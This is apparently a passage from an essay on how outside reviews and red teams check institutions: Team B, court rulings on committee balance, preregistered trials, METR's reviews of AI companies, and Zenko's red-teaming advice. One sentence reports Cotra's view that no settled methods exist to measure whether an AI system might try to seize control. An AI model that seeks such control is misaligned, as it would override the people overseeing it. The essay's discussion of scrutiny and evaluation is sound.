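The Act would not have helped in most of the cases in the table. Its text, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, exempts any committee that the CIA establishes or uses, so it would not have covered Team B. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that the Act generally applies to groups that advise the president or a federal agency and include at least one person from outside the federal workforce. Company reviews and units staffed entirely by officials therefore fall outside it.

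Judges have also been reluctant to enforce the balance rule. *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters 2012) called it "essentially dormant". Two federal appeals courts would not review a committee's balance, and at least two others would review it but gave agencies a lot of leeway. In a 1989 case about a food safety committee, on which six of the 18 members worked in the food industry, Judge Laurence Silberman thought it "quite artificial and arbitrary" for judges to sort opinions into a few categories. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith 2008), the Ninth Circuit likewise found "no meaningful standards to apply".

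Two later rulings went against the government but did little to stop it using the reports. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr appointed 18 current or former law enforcement officials, and no one else, to a commission on policing, although he had stressed the need to hear from civil rights groups and defence lawyers. In *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the government did "not really defend" the membership as balanced, and he halted the commission's work. A month later he let the report come out with a disclaimer and declined to ban its use altogether, according to JURIST's *Federal judge approves release of controversial Trump administration police reform report* (2020).

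The climate panel's case ended in much the same way. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken the Act. The department had not denied that the group lacked balance, but argued that the Act did not apply to it. Young did not stop the department from using the report, which the Environmental Protection Agency had already cited in a proposal to repeal the legal basis for much of US climate policy. The lawsuit was more useful in forcing the release of records, which showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

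Balancing a panel's membership can also weaken its conclusions. In his separate views on Team B for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Wallop wrote that officials seeking consensus hedge so carefully that they can later point to a paragraph that fits whatever happened. He wanted separate teams, each making "the best possible case" for what the evidence seemed to indicate. A panel split between Pipes and his opponents might have agreed only that Soviet aims were uncertain, and dropped the useful charge of mirror-imaging.

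Walters proposed a better test, whether the committee's record includes all the relevant viewpoints, whoever its members are. Under that test, Team B could have kept its pessimists, but it would have had to present and answer the argument that the Soviets were hardening their command posts to deter an attack. The experiments on dissent support having real disagreement in a group, but they don't show that a judge could enforce it.

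### Fixed criteria and guaranteed publication

Medicine provides the best evidence for deciding in advance what counts as a result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had begun to register that measure publicly in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

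Anthropic, for example, had put a number on its warning threshold, so METR could disagree with the company about something definite. But a sponsor can also choose a criterion that almost no evidence would meet, such as "mandate removal" at OpenAI.

For many questions about AI, nobody yet knows what the criterion should be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Cotra wants more of the evidence made public so that standards can develop. Criteria are easier to set for some strategic questions. For example, a sponsor could say today how many rivals would have to copy Anthropic's safety measures, and by when, for Anthropic's strategy to count as working.

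There is also good evidence that readers are misled when sponsors or authors decide what appears. Published antidepressant trials looked far better than the full set that regulators saw. Organizations working in intelligence or AI safety can rarely promise to publish everything. METR's partial solution is to state what is missing. In its study of four companies, METR wrote that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Its November review of Anthropic includes a similar statement. These statements place little burden on the company, but they rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

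Publishing witnesses' names can discourage them from speaking openly. In the climate case, the judge ordered the government to name the federal employees who had commented on the panel's report, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Employees who expect to be named may say less next time, particularly if the head of their department wants the report to succeed. Publishing the terms of reference and the findings but not the names avoids much of this problem. Withholding names would have protected witnesses less at OpenAI, because so few people had dealt with both Altman and the board.

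Team B's work was meant to be secret, but it leaked. Hart thought the leaks gave the public only one side, and that the Director of Central Intelligence should instead regularly review what could safely be released.

### Advice that rests on experience

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed "multiple advocacy" in 1972. Officials who really disagree argue their cases before the president, and a neutral manager, normally the national security adviser, makes sure each side has enough information, staff and time. The manager should not argue for any option, but can bring in someone to argue for one that nobody has raised.

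The American cases show why a neutral manager is attractive. Such a manager would not have let the CIA send junior analysts to face Pipes's panel. In September 2002, the deputy national security adviser heard the Pentagon's case on Iraq and al-Qaeda with nobody from the CIA there to respond, although his office was supposed to ensure that both sides were heard.

The cases also show how hard it is to find a neutral manager. Kissinger was national security adviser when the advisory board complained in 1975, and détente was largely his policy, so he was hardly neutral. In a company, the job might fall to a chief executive who wrote the strategy. Multiple advocacy also needs advocates who disagree, and Israel's agencies did not disagree in 2023. George argued from historical cases, which make the idea plausible but can't show how often it improves decisions.

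Zenko found six best practices and singled out three at the Council on Foreign Relations launch of his book. The boss must support the red team, the team must be neither too close to its target nor too far from it, and the organisation must be willing to act on bad news. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance similarly advises commanders to plan for red teaming from the start and give the team clear objectives.

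The boss's support helps keep a red team from being ignored, but it doesn't keep the team from becoming an advocate. Wolfowitz's enthusiastic support for the Pentagon's Iraq analysts was part of the problem. The advice about distance fits the cases better. A Marine told Zenko that his red team had been treated like the children's table, out of the way and ignored. METR's greater distance meant that it knew less until its staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

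Acting on a red team's findings may also require powers that the sponsor lacks. Zenko said that when the Federal Aviation Administration's red team got through airport security, the agency could impose only a small fine on the airline, and arbitration then reduced the fine to almost nothing.

Zenko based his advice on interviews with red teamers. He warned that companies were the most secretive group he studied and that consultants tell only stories of success. *The President Has No Clothes* (Nettles, 2010) recommends mandatory training in red-team methods for all homeland security leaders, based on one case study and some historical examples. Nettles had served on three military red teams, so his advice is informed, but neither he nor Zenko measured whether organisations that follow such advice make better decisions.

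The evidence for requiring a written reply is even weaker and comes mainly from a few episodes. Aman required replies, but the devil's advocate's paper on Egypt did not get one, so the rule needed someone to enforce it. If the Israeli navy's researchers had been required to send their reply about Hezbollah's missiles, a superior might have noticed that their argument depended on what they thought Iran would find logical. The AI 2027 forecasters replied to titotal voluntarily and revised their forecast.

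A leader can always answer a red team with a few bland sentences, but even that reply, if dated and signed, can help outsiders tell whether the leader disregarded the findings or the exercise was only for show.
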